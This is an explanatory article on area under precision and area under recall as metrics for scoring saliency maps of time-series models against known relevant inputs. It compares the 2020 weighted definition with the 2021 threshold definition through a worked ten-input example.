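# Area under precision and area under recall: scoring saliency maps against known relevant inputs

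## Saliency maps, known relevant inputs, precision and recall

Area under precision (AUP) and area under recall (AUR) score saliency maps, which explain a machine-learning model's prediction. A saliency map is an array with one score per input for how much that input mattered to the prediction. AUP and AUR can be used only when someone knows in advance which inputs should matter. Researchers use them mainly for models of time series. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) and *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) define AUP and AUR with different formulas. Both versions build on precision and recall, which are much older measures from information retrieval and the testing of classifiers.

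### What a saliency map contains

A multivariate time series records several variables at successive time steps. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a neural network on such data to predict whether an intensive-care patient would die, using 48 hours of records on 31 variables. With T time steps and N variables, a model has T × N inputs, which can be arranged in a table. A saliency map is a table of the same shape that gives each input a score. Each map concerns a single prediction, so every patient in this example gets a separate map of 48 × 31 = 1,488 scores.

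Saliency methods, which produce these maps, differ mostly in how they probe the model. Gradient methods use the slope of the model's output with respect to each input. The best-known of them, Integrated Gradients, averages this slope along a straight path from a neutral baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by the input minus the baseline. The baseline is usually all zeros or the mean of the data, according to the survey *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023).

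Perturbation methods change the inputs and measure how the output changes. Feature occlusion replaces an input, or a block of inputs, with a baseline value. Feature permutation swaps an input's values between the examples in a batch. Shapley value sampling starts from a baseline, restores the real inputs one at a time in random order, and credits each with the change in output that follows. It averages these credits over many random orders, as described in *Shapley Value Sampling*, part of the documentation for Captum, a widely used software library.

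A learned-mask method fits the map itself. Dynamask, proposed by Crabbé and van der Schaar, gives every input a number between 0 and 1. An input with a number near 1 stays as it is, while one with a number near 0 is mostly replaced with values that the same variable takes at neighbouring times. An optimiser adjusts the numbers so that the prediction changes as little as possible while only a chosen fraction of the inputs stays intact. A penalty term pushes each number towards 0 or 1, so the finished map is almost binary. Most other methods spread their scores quite differently, which matters a good deal for AUP and AUR. Ismail and colleagues plotted the scores of nearly a dozen gradient and perturbation methods from highest to lowest and found that, with few exceptions, they fell roughly exponentially, leaving a few large values and a long tail of small ones.

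### Where known relevant inputs come from

Nobody can read off from a trained network which of 1,488 inputs it relied on. With a photograph, a viewer can at least see whether the bright part of the saliency map falls on the dog or on the grass behind it, but Ismail and colleagues point out that people have no such intuition for multivariate time series. Crabbé and van der Schaar add that how well a saliency method finds the relevant inputs depends on the model as well as on the method. A bad map may come from a good method applied to a network that learned the wrong thing.

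One way to avoid both problems is to replace the network with a function written by hand. In the version that Crabbé and van der Schaar used, the output is the sum of the squares of a few chosen variables at certain time steps and zero at all others. Every input outside the formula is irrelevant by construction, and there is no training that could go wrong. However, such a function is far simpler than anything people want explained.

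Planting a signal in the data is closer to practice. Ismail and colleagues generated random series with 50 variables and 50 time steps, added a constant to a block of cells in one class of examples, subtracted it from the block in the other class, and trained networks to tell the classes apart. Only the block distinguishes the classes, so its cells should get high saliency. Many research groups have written their own generators of this kind. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) is a shared software package that adds a pattern to a background signal and stores the pattern's location. With a planted signal, the experimenter knows where the information is, but not whether the network uses all of it.

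The remaining option is to have an expert mark the relevant inputs. A cardiologist might mark the abnormal beats in a heart recording, and a good map for a model that detects the abnormality should then score those beats highly. This method uses real data, but Baer notes that real datasets rarely include such marks, and an expert's marks may not match what the model uses.

All three routes produce a ground-truth mask, an array of the same shape as the saliency map, with a 1 for each relevant input and a 0 for every other input. (In Dynamask, "mask" refers to the saliency map under test.) The share of ones in the ground-truth mask is the base rate, which varies widely between tests. In the benchmark by Ismail and colleagues, it is below 5% for the datasets that imitate rare events and above 35% for those with a normal-sized block.

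### Precision and recall at one threshold

A saliency map holds graded scores and a ground-truth mask holds only zeros and ones, so a comparison needs some way of turning scores into decisions. A threshold does this. Every input that scores at or above the threshold counts as selected, and every other input does not. Each input then falls into one of four groups:

- true positives (TP), relevant and selected
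- false positives (FP), irrelevant but selected
- false negatives (FN), relevant but not selected
- true negatives (TN), irrelevant and not selected

Precision is the fraction of the selected inputs that are relevant, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the fraction of the relevant inputs that are selected, TP / (TP + FN). If 100 inputs are relevant, selecting only one of them gives perfect precision but 1% recall. Selecting every input gives perfect recall, but precision is then just the fraction of all inputs that are relevant.

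Precision also changes with the base rate, even when nothing else does. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, show this with two sets of 20 items. In both sets, a classifier selects 60% of the positives and 40% of the negatives. Precision is 6/10 in the set with ten positives and ten negatives, but drops to 3/9 in the set with five positives and fifteen negatives. Recall is 0.6 in both. A precision of 0.33 for a saliency map may therefore be poor on one test and respectable on another, and is hard to interpret without the base rate.

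For example, a model might have ten inputs, four of them relevant, giving a base rate of 0.4. A saliency map scores the relevant inputs 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the irrelevant inputs 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. The map is decent, but it scores one irrelevant input (0.5) above a relevant one (0.4) and misses another relevant input, which scores 0.

At a threshold of 0.5, the selection contains the inputs that score 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5. Two of the three are relevant, so precision is 2/3, and recall is 2/4. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 adds one input, which is relevant, so precision and recall both rise to 3/4.

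Lowering the threshold further produces a series of selections, each containing the one before. Ten inputs with seven distinct scores give seven selections, because the selection changes only when the threshold reaches another score.

| Threshold | Inputs selected | True positives | False positives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
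| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Lowering the threshold never removes an input, so recall can only rise or stay level. Precision can move in either direction, and here it falls, rises and falls again.

### The precision-recall curve and its area

Any single threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a common remedy is to use all of them. The precision-recall curve plots the last two columns of the table against each other, with recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical one. The area under it, AUPRC, is the average precision over the range of recall from 0 to 1. The usual way to compute it from a finite list, and the one that scikit-learn's *average_precision_score* implements, weights the precision at each threshold by the gain in recall since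 the threshold before:

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

Only the rows where recall goes up contribute to the average precision. In the example, these are the thresholds 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Recall rises by 0.25 at each, so the average precision is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.4) = 0.7875.

The result depends slightly on how ties are treated. Four inputs in the example, one relevant and three not, share the score 0, and the calculation above includes them all at once. *When, Not How Much* (Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026), a study of how well forecasting models rank time steps by their chance of containing an event, uses this convention because no threshold can separate equal scores. Averaging over all possible orders of the four inputs would give 0.81 instead. Ties at zero are common in saliency maps. For example, on a hand-written function, occlusion gives exactly zero to every input that the formula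 doesn't use.

Whether an AUPRC is good depends on what a random ranking would score. Saito and Rehmsmeier put that value at the base rate, which would be 0.40 here. This is accurate for large arrays but too low for small ones. Schoess and von Wangenheim derive the exact average when the scores are fixed and the relevant inputs are chosen at random, and their formula gives 0.52 for the ten-input map. On a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect ranking is 1, the map's 0.79 becomes 0.55. The correction is small for the 2,500 inputs of a 50-by-50 series.

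### AUROC, and why only the ranking counts

The other common summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate. The false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the fraction of irrelevant inputs that the selection wrongly includes. *Resolving power* (Beam, 2023) explains that AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen relevant input outscores a randomly chosen irrelevant one, with ties counted as half. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The relevant inputs at 1.0 and 0.6 each outscore all six irrelevant inputs, the one at 0.4 outscores five, and the one at 0 outscores none but ties with three. The total is 18.5 out of 24, an AUROC of 0.77. A random ranking gets 0.5 on average, whatever the base rate.

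Because the receiver operating characteristic curve does not depend on the base rate, it can make a map look better than it is. Hughes-Oliver (2018), in *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms*, considers a threshold with a recall of 0.99 and a false positive rate of 0.01, which is close to ideal on that curve. If one item in a thousand is positive, precision at that threshold is 0.09, so about ten of every eleven selected items are false positives.

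AUPRC is not simply the better measure when relevant inputs are rare, and *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets out to refute the widespread belief that it is. The paper shows that AUROC is 1 minus the average false positive rate, taken at the scores of the positive items. AUPRC has nearly the same form, but it divides each false positive rate by the share of all items selected at that score, and multiplies the average by the share of negatives. The share selected is small near the top of the ranking, so a mistake there lowers AUPRC more than one further down. In the ten-input map, swapping the scores of the irrelevant input at 0.5 and the relevant one at 0.4 raises AUROC by 1/24 and average precision by 0.063. If the last relevant input had scored 0.05 rather than 0, swapping its score with that of the irrelevant input at 0.1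 would also raise AUROC by 1/24, but would raise average precision by only 0.024. Someone who will look at only the few highest-scoring inputs therefore has more reason to prefer AUPRC than someone who wants every relevant input found.

AUPRC and AUROC both depend only on the order of the scores. Any increasing transformation of the scores therefore leaves the precision-recall and ROC curves unchanged, which Hughes-Oliver lists among their basic properties. Squaring every score in the example turns the relevant inputs into 1.0, 0.36, 0.16 and 0, and the irrelevant ones into 0.25, 0.04, 0.01, 0, 0 and 0. The order and the ties stay the same, so average precision remains 0.79 and AUROC 0.77. But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, the selection drops from three inputs to one, precision rises from 0.67 to 1, and recall falls from 0.5 to 0.25. AUP and AUR average precision and recall over cut-offs that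 depend on the sizes of the scores, so they can change even when the ranking does not.

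## Two definitions of area under precision and area under recall

Averaging precision or recall over many cut-offs requires choosing where the cut-offs go and how to calculate the metric at each one. Ismail and colleagues (2020) and Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021) made both choices differently. The 2020 definition weights each input by its saliency, so we call it the "weighted definition". The 2021 definition moves a threshold from 0 to 1 and counts inputs, so we call it the "threshold definition".

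### The weighted definition

The weighted definition grew out of a removal test, which replaces the inputs that a map ranks highest and measures how much worse the model then performs. Removing a fixed number of inputs at each step would rely on rank alone. Ismail and colleagues objected to this because two inputs with neighbouring ranks can have very different scores. They set the cut-offs by saliency instead:

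1. Sort all inputs from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Select inputs from the top until together they hold about a share d of the map's total saliency.
3. Compare the selection with the ground-truth mask and calculate precision and recall.
4. Repeat this for d = 0, 10, 20, …, 100%, and take the area under each of the two curves over d.

At every level of d, they also replaced the selected inputs with values from the distribution that had generated the background, and recorded the model's accuracy. AUP and AUR do not use that accuracy, but score the selected inputs directly. They were added because accuracy alone is hard to interpret. If it stays level after the replacement, the map may have picked the wrong inputs, or it may have picked the right ones but left the network enough other information to stay accurate.

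The formulas are in the paper's appendix, *Supplementary Material* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020). They keep the four groups of true and false positives and negatives, but add up the saliency in each group where the ordinary formulas count its members:

weighted precision = saliency of TP / (saliency of TP + saliency of FP)

weighted recall = saliency of TP / (saliency of TP + saliency of FN)

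The first formula divides by the total saliency of the selected inputs, and the second divides by the total saliency of all relevant inputs, whether selected or not. Both formulas require scores of zero or more, because a share of the total means little when positive and negative scores cancel. A map with signed scores has to be converted first, for instance by taking absolute values.

Ismail and colleagues say they use the weights because saliency varies so much from input to input. Their evidence is that scores fall roughly exponentially with rank, both in synthetic data with planted signals and in brain scans from the Human Connectome Project, where networks had to identify the task a person was performing in the scanner. They note one exception on the synthetic data, feature ablation, which is closely related to feature occlusion.

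Suppose an idealised map of 2,500 inputs has a top score of 1 and the scores halve every 100 ranks. The input at rank 301 then scores 1/8. If both this input and the top one are irrelevant, they count equally as mistakes in ordinary precision, but the top one counts eight times as much in weighted precision. The cut-offs are also unevenly spaced when measured in inputs. The 10% level selects 16 inputs, the 50% level 100 and the 90% level 333, and the final step to 100% adds the other 2,167.

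### The ten-input map under the weighted definition

In the ten-input map from the previous section, total saliency is 2.8, of which 2.0 is on the relevant inputs. The table shows the selection growing from the most salient input down, with ordinary recall in the last column for comparison.

| Inputs selected | Score of the input added | Relevant? | Share of total saliency | Weighted precision | Weighted recall | Ordinary recall |
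|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | yes | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.6 | yes | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.5 | no | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.4 | yes | 0.89 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.2 | no | 0.96 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.1 | no | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0 (four inputs) | one of the four | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the third row, for example, the selected inputs have a total saliency of 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.1, of which 1.6 comes from relevant inputs. Weighted precision is 1.6 / 2.1 = 0.76 and weighted recall is 1.6 / 2.0 = 0.80.

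Weighted recall reaches 1 at the fourth input, although the map has missed one of the four relevant inputs. The missed input has a score of 0, so it adds nothing to the saliency of the false negatives. Ordinary recall at that point is 0.75. Weighted recall is awkward as a measure of recall because it penalizes a map least for missing the relevant inputs with the lowest scores.

The areas depend on how one reads "about a share d". The top input alone holds 36% of the saliency, so no selection comes close to 10% or 20%. If the selection stops as soon as it holds at least d, it contains one input for every d up to 0.36, two from there to 0.57, three up to 0.75, and so on. Each row's precision then counts in proportion to the saliency of the input that the row adds:

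AUP = (1.0 × 1.00 + 0.6 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.71) / 2.8 = 0.90

The same sum with the recall column gives an AUR of 0.74. Averaging over only the ten levels from 10% to 100% gives an AUP of 0.88 and an AUR of 0.77. This leaves out the 0% level, where the selection is empty and precision is 0/0. Ismail and colleagues give no formula for the area, so both calculations fit their description. In a map of 2,500 inputs the difference is usually small, because a single input seldom holds much of the total saliency.

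Ismail and colleagues also report an area called AUPR, which differs from the AUPRC of the previous section because it plots weighted precision against weighted recall. The ten-input map has an average precision of 0.79 with ordinary precision and recall, and 0.96 with the weighted versions. In addition to overall precision and recall, they calculate both separately for variables and for time steps, counting a time step as relevant if any variable carries the signal then. A map can do well on time steps and badly on variables, so an AUP from this benchmark should be labeled as overall, variable or time-step.

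### The threshold definition

Crabbé and van der Schaar start from a saliency map whose scores lie between 0 and 1. Dynamask produces such maps directly. For other methods, they subtract the lowest score from every entry and divide by the highest original score. As printed, this formula gives a top score of 1 only if the lowest score was 0. Scores from −0.5 to 1, for example, would end up between 0 and 1.5. They probably meant min-max normalisation, since their definition of a mask requires entries between 0 and 1. Min-max normalisation divides by the difference between the highest and lowest scores, which always gives that range.

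The rest uses ordinary, counted precision and recall, written P(τ) and R(τ) for a threshold τ between 0 and 1. The two areas are the integrals of these curves over the threshold:

AUP = ∫₀¹ P(τ) dτ

AUR = ∫₀¹ R(τ) dτ

Since the interval has length 1, each integral is an average. AUP is the expected precision when the threshold is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and AUR is the expected recall.

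Crabbé and van der Schaar treat the search for relevant inputs as a binary classification task. In one sentence of the paper's appendix, they justify averaging over thresholds by writing that the integral evaluates a method with "several levels of tolerance on what is considered as a salient feature". A strict user might call an input important only if it scores above 0.9, while a lenient one might accept anything above 0.2, and the integral includes both thresholds. It also weights every threshold equally. They give no argument for this equal weighting, which has large effects on maps whose scores cluster near 0.

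The scores in the ten-input map already run from 0 to 1. Precision and recall change only when the threshold crosses one of these scores, so each integral reduces to a sum over six bands.

| Threshold band | Width | Inputs selected | P(τ) | R(τ) | Width × P | Width × R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
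| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.067 | 0.050 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.060 | 0.075 |
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.050 | 0.075 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | | | 0.827 | 0.500 |

AUP is 0.83 and AUR is 0.50. Nearly half of the AUP comes from the top band, where only one input is selected. That band is wide only because the second-highest score is 0.6. If that score were 0.9, the ranking would be the same but the top band would be 0.1 wide.

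The relevant input with a score of 0 does count here. No threshold above 0 selects it, so recall never rises above 0.75. Only a threshold of exactly 0 would select all ten inputs, giving a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.4, and that single point adds nothing to either integral because it has no width.

### Why the numbers cannot be compared

The ten-input map has an AUR of 0.74 under one definition and 0.50 under the other. The definitions use different cut-offs, and one counts inputs while the other weighs them. To see which difference matters more, one can calculate the AUR for the two mixed cases, which combine the cut-offs of one definition with the counting or weighing of the other.

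| How precision and recall are calculated | What sets the cut-offs | AUP | AUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting inputs | Threshold | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Counting inputs | Share of saliency | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Weighting by saliency | Threshold | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Weighting by saliency | Share of saliency | 0.90 | 0.74 |

The first row is the threshold definition and the last is the weighted one. Changing the cut-offs changes AUR by at most 0.03, whereas switching from counts to weights changes it by more than 0.25. Switching to weights also affects AUP more than changing the cut-offs does, though all four AUP values are close together.

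The cut-offs may matter even less for real maps than for this small one. In a map whose scores fall exponentially from 1 towards 0, the inputs that score at least τ hold about 1 − τ of the total saliency. In the idealised map of 2,500 inputs, a threshold of 0.5 selects the top 100 inputs, which hold half the saliency. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 then produces the same selections at the same rate as raising the share from 0 to 1, so the definitions differ only in their weights. Dynamask's maps, by contrast, are nearly binary. If 100 inputs score 1 and all the others score 0, every threshold above 0 selects all 100 at once, while raising the share of saliency adds them gradually, in an order that the map does not determine.

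A result under one definition cannot be converted to the other, because the two can rank a pair of maps in opposite orders. Squaring every score in the ten-input map does not change AUPRC, but it raises one version of AUR and lowers the other.

| | AUP, threshold definition | AUR, threshold definition | AUP, weighted definition | AUR, weighted definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
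| Squared scores | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

Squaring lowers the map's recall by about a quarter under the threshold definition, because fewer thresholds select the relevant inputs with middling scores. Recall rises slightly under the weighted definition, because the top input now holds 66% of the relevant saliency, up from 50%, and so even the smallest selection appears to recover most of it. The two definitions therefore rank the original and squared maps in opposite order on AUR.

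AUR values from the two papers are not directly comparable, because the formulas, data and models differ, but the similarity of the tests makes this easy to miss. Crabbé and van der Schaar took the idea for two of their tests, with rare relevant variables and rare relevant time steps, from the 2020 benchmark by Ismail and colleagues, and used the same grid of 50 variables by 50 time steps. In their test with rare relevant variables, Integrated Gradients has an AUR of 0.14. Ismail and colleagues report an AUR of 0.457 for plain gradients on one of their own datasets of that size. A reader comparing the two figures could wrongly conclude that plain gradients find three times as many of the relevant inputs.

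### Which definition later papers use

*Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021), which tests a training procedure meant to give networks clearer saliency maps, applies the weighted definitions of AUP and AUR to the 2020 benchmark. It reports each value as a difference from a random baseline because the baseline may vary between models. In the original benchmark, this baseline came from shuffling the scores of a randomly chosen saliency method over the inputs. The difference is 0 for a map that scores the same as the baseline and negative for one that scores lower, so it is not comparable with a plain AUP or AUR under either definition.

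Recent papers that propose new saliency methods tend to use the threshold definition. Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSAE*, cite Crabbé and van der Schaar for AUP and AUR. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) gives the two integrals over τ. Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues (2026), in *CoLaX*, give the full definition, including the threshold rule and the integrals, but credit it to a 2023 paper on TimeX. They cite the 2020 benchmark only as an example of gradient-based saliency. These three papers are a small sample, but they come from separate projects and none of them uses the weighted version. A 2026 paper that reports AUP and AUR without further explanation probably uses the threshold definition.

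Papers that share a definition can still differ in how they apply it. Zhang and colleagues score maps with one entry per time step, so their precision and recall count time steps, whereas Crabbé and van der Schaar count every combination of time step and variable. The scaling also differs, because Zhang and colleagues divide each map by its highest score without subtracting the lowest. The two procedures agree whenever some time step scores 0, as happens when part of the series lies outside every segment that Zhang and colleagues' method considers. Otherwise the scaled scores differ, and so do AUP and AUR.

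These papers also report AUPRC, which Oublal and colleagues and *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* misleadingly say combines AUP and AUR. AUPRC does draw on the same precision and recall values, but it can't be calculated from the two areas alone. Squaring the scores changed both areas but not AUPRC. In the results on heart recordings in *CoLaX*, the rival method ShapeX has a higher AUP than CoLaX (0.840 against 0.765) and a higher AUR (0.696 against 0.674), but a lower AUPRC (0.723 against 0.741). Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that CoLaX balances precision and recall better. A simpler reading is that CoLaX ranks the time steps slightly better, while the sizes of ShapeX's scores raise its AUP and AUR, which are averages over thresholds.

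When a paper doesn't state its formula, readers can often infer it from the wording. "Weighted" precision, percentages of total saliency and "levels of degradation" all point to the 2020 version, while a detection threshold τ points to the 2021 one. A citation also helps, but it only shows which formula the researchers had in mind, and the code that produced the numbers may use a different one.

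## What the formulas imply for any saliency map

We can calculate what AUP and AUR reward from their printed definitions, before looking at any experiment. The results below are such calculations, not published findings, except where a sentence names its source. They treat each area as an exact integral, which software only approximates.

### Threshold definition: AUR is a mean score

Take one relevant input whose normalised score is m. Every threshold up to m selects it, and no higher threshold does. The thresholds run evenly from 0 to 1, so a fraction m of them select this input. With K relevant inputs, recall averaged over all thresholds is therefore

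AUR = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_K) / K

AUR is the mean normalised score of the relevant inputs. In the ten-input map these score 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so AUR is 2.0 / 4 = 0.50, the same as the sum over threshold bands in the previous section.

The scores of the irrelevant inputs do not appear in this formula, so a map can get a high AUR by scoring everything highly. A map that gives every input a score of 1 has a perfect AUR. Min-max normalisation is undefined for such a map, because it gives 0/0, but Dynamask needs no normalisation and could return it. In one test by Crabbé and van der Schaar, Integrated Gradients had the highest AUR of nine methods, 0.78, but it scored 87% of the inputs above 0.5 when only a third were relevant.

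Irrelevant inputs can still change AUR indirectly, because they may set the minimum or maximum used in normalisation. Suppose one irrelevant input in the ten-input map scores −1 instead of 0. Min-max normalisation then adds 1 to every score and divides by 2, so an input with no saliency ends up at 0.5. The relevant inputs move to 1.0, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. AUR rises from 0.50 to 0.75, and AUP falls from 0.83 to 0.64. The ranking barely changes, and AUPRC rises only from 0.79 to 0.80. Taking absolute values before normalising would instead give an AUR of 0.50 but an AUP of 0.53, because the input at −1 would tie for the top score. A paper that compares methods with signed scores therefore needs to report how it handled the signs.

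Normalised scanpath saliency, a close relative of AUR, avoids much of this trouble. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) analyses it among other measures for saliency maps that predict where people will look in a photograph. The measure subtracts the map's mean from every score, divides by the standard deviation, and averages the results at the places where people looked. Baer includes a version for model explanations in *xaitimesynth*, with the marked inputs in place of the gaze points. Like AUR, it is a mean score over the relevant inputs, but high scores elsewhere raise the map's mean and so lower the result. The chance level is 0. The ten-input map gets 0.68, so its relevant inputs score on average 0.68 standard deviations above the map's mean. Changing the one irrelevant score to −1 lowers this to 0.64, a much smaller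 change than AUR's rise from 0.50 to 0.75.

### Threshold definition: AUP depends on the gaps between scores

The same sum over threshold bands gives AUP for any map. If the scores in descending order are m₁ = 1, m₂, …, mₙ, and Pₖ is the precision of the top k inputs, then

AUP = (m₁ − m₂) P₁ + (m₂ − m₃) P₂ + … + (mₙ₋₁ − mₙ) Pₙ₋₁ + mₙ Pₙ

Each precision value counts in proportion to the gap between consecutive scores. Tied scores have no gap, so their order does not matter.

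A single outlier can therefore determine AUP. If the top input scores 1 and the next one scores g, the top input alone determines a share 1 − g of the average. AUP is then at least 1 − g if the top input is relevant, however bad the rest of the map is, and below g if it is irrelevant. In the ten-input map, shrinking every score except the highest to a tenth of its value leaves the order unchanged but raises AUP from 0.83 to 0.98. If the outlier is then made irrelevant and the third-ranked input relevant in its place, AUP drops to 0.04, while AUPRC drops only from 0.79 to 0.58.

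Larger maps spread the weight over more inputs, but unevenly. In the idealised map of 2,500 inputs from the previous section, the top 100 inputs determine half of AUP and the top 333 determine 90%, so AUP for such a map mostly measures whether the highest-ranked inputs are relevant.

AUR is also a sum over gaps, with the same weights but with recall in place of precision. Rescaling the scores changes the weights but not the precision and recall values. The table shows how raising every score to a power affects the ten-input map. The previous section covered squaring.

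| Power applied to every score | AUP | AUR | AUPRC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 1/2 (square root) | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 1 (original scores) | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Very large | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Raising the scores to a power close to 0 pushes every non-zero score towards 1, so nearly all thresholds select the same six inputs, three of them relevant. A very large power pushes every score except the highest towards 0, so nearly all thresholds select only the top input. Between these extremes, the same ranking can have an AUP anywhere from 0.50 to 1.00 and an AUR anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. Taking square roots of the scores would therefore raise AUR without finding any more relevant inputs. In this map it would also lower AUP, but in a map whose top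 input is irrelevant, taking roots can raise both.

Averaging over thresholds does keep the ranking of methods from depending on one chosen threshold. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) compared seven saliency methods on 500 images of skin lesions. It scored them by intersection over union, the area shared by the selection and the marked lesion divided by the total area they cover. At a threshold of 0.3, a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients scored 0.198 and LIME, a perturbation method, scored 0.157. At 0.7, the smoothed version scored 0.054 and LIME still scored 0.157. Aksoy therefore integrates the score over thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and calls the result "threshold-free", but it still depends on the scale of the saliency values. Taking their square roots moves the score at threshold 0.3 to threshold 0.55, which changes the integral.

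### Weighted definition: one curve determines the other

Let M be the share of the map's total saliency that falls on relevant inputs, and let d be the share that the selection holds. With weighted precision written as P(d), the selection's relevant saliency is d × P(d) as a share of the total. Dividing this by M, the relevant saliency in the whole map, gives weighted recall:

R(d) = d × P(d) / M

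When the selection includes the whole map, recall is 1, so M equals the precision at d = 100%. The precision curve therefore determines the entire recall curve, and AUR under this definition is not an independent measurement.

The formula assumes that the selection holds exactly a share d of the total saliency, which is nearly true when no single input holds much of it. Under that assumption, if a map puts all of its saliency on relevant inputs, M and P(d) are both 1, so R(d) = d and AUR is 0.5. After a random shuffle of the scores in any large map, precision is close to M at every level, so R(d) is about d and AUR is again about 0.5. A flawless map and a random one therefore get nearly the same AUR, and only AUP distinguishes them.

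Precision cannot exceed 1, so recall can be no higher than d / M, and it can never exceed 1 either. The best possible curve rises in a straight line, reaches 1 at d = M and stays there. The area under it is

M/2 + (1 − M) = 1 − M/2

A map reaches this maximum when every relevant input scores higher than every irrelevant one. The minimum is M/2, which occurs when a map ranks all the irrelevant inputs first. An AUR of 0.7 is therefore impossible for a map with 80% of its saliency on relevant inputs, but unremarkable for one with 20%. A map can get an AUR close to 1 only by ranking the relevant inputs first while putting most of its saliency on irrelevant ones, which is undesirable in a saliency map.

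An AUR below 0.5 means saliency on irrelevant inputs tends to rank higher than saliency on relevant ones. If Ismail and colleagues' code follows the printed formulas, this applies to their tabulated results for two datasets, where AUR ranges from 0.39 to 0.47.

The previous section gave the ten-input map an AUR of 0.74, although its M of 0.71 should limit AUR to at most 0.64. The value is too high because the map's top input holds 36% of the saliency, and a selection that must include whole inputs overshoots most values of d. If the selection could include part of an input, AUR would be 0.61. The same overshoot explains why squaring the scores appeared to raise weighted AUR from 0.74 to 0.78. With partial inputs, squaring lowers it from 0.61 to 0.57. Threshold AUR and weighted AUR can still disagree on large maps. Giving weak scores to the irrelevant inputs of a perfect binary map leaves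 threshold AUR at 1 but raises weighted AUR above 0.5.

The weighted definition ignores relevant inputs with a score of 0, as the ten-input map showed, and this can matter a lot in a large map. Suppose 100 inputs are relevant. One map gives all of them a score of 1, another gives only 50 of them a score of 1, and both give all remaining inputs a score of 0. Both maps have a weighted AUP of 1 and a weighted AUR of about 0.5. Under the threshold definition, the first map has an AUR of 1 and the second has an AUR of 0.5.

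### Relevance mass accuracy

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, call M relevance mass accuracy. They tested saliency methods on a model that answers questions about computer-generated scenes, such as what material a tiny cyan sphere is made of. The ground-truth mask for that question contains the sphere's pixels. Relevance mass accuracy is the total saliency inside the mask divided by the total over the whole image. The ten-input map gets 2.0 / 2.8 = 0.71.

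Arras and colleagues pair mass accuracy with relevance rank accuracy, which takes as many top-ranked inputs as the mask contains and reports the fraction that lie inside it. In the example, three of the top four inputs are relevant, so rank accuracy is 0.75. Precision and recall are equal at this cut-off because the number of selected inputs equals the number of relevant ones. Rescaling the scores can change mass accuracy but not rank accuracy. For example, squaring them raises mass accuracy from 0.71 to 0.84.

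Neither measure requires the map to cover the whole mask evenly. Arras and colleagues chose them partly for this reason, since a model may recognise an object from only part of its surface. Threshold AUR is stricter and reaches 1 only if every relevant input has the top score. Mass accuracy also punishes the all-ones map, which gets only the base rate. When the lowest score in the map is 0, the two are linked by

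relevance mass accuracy = base rate × threshold AUR / mean score of the whole map

For the ten-input map, this is 0.4 × 0.50 / 0.28 = 0.71. If a paper that reports threshold AUR also reported the mean score and the base rate, readers could work out what share of the saliency fell on the relevant inputs.

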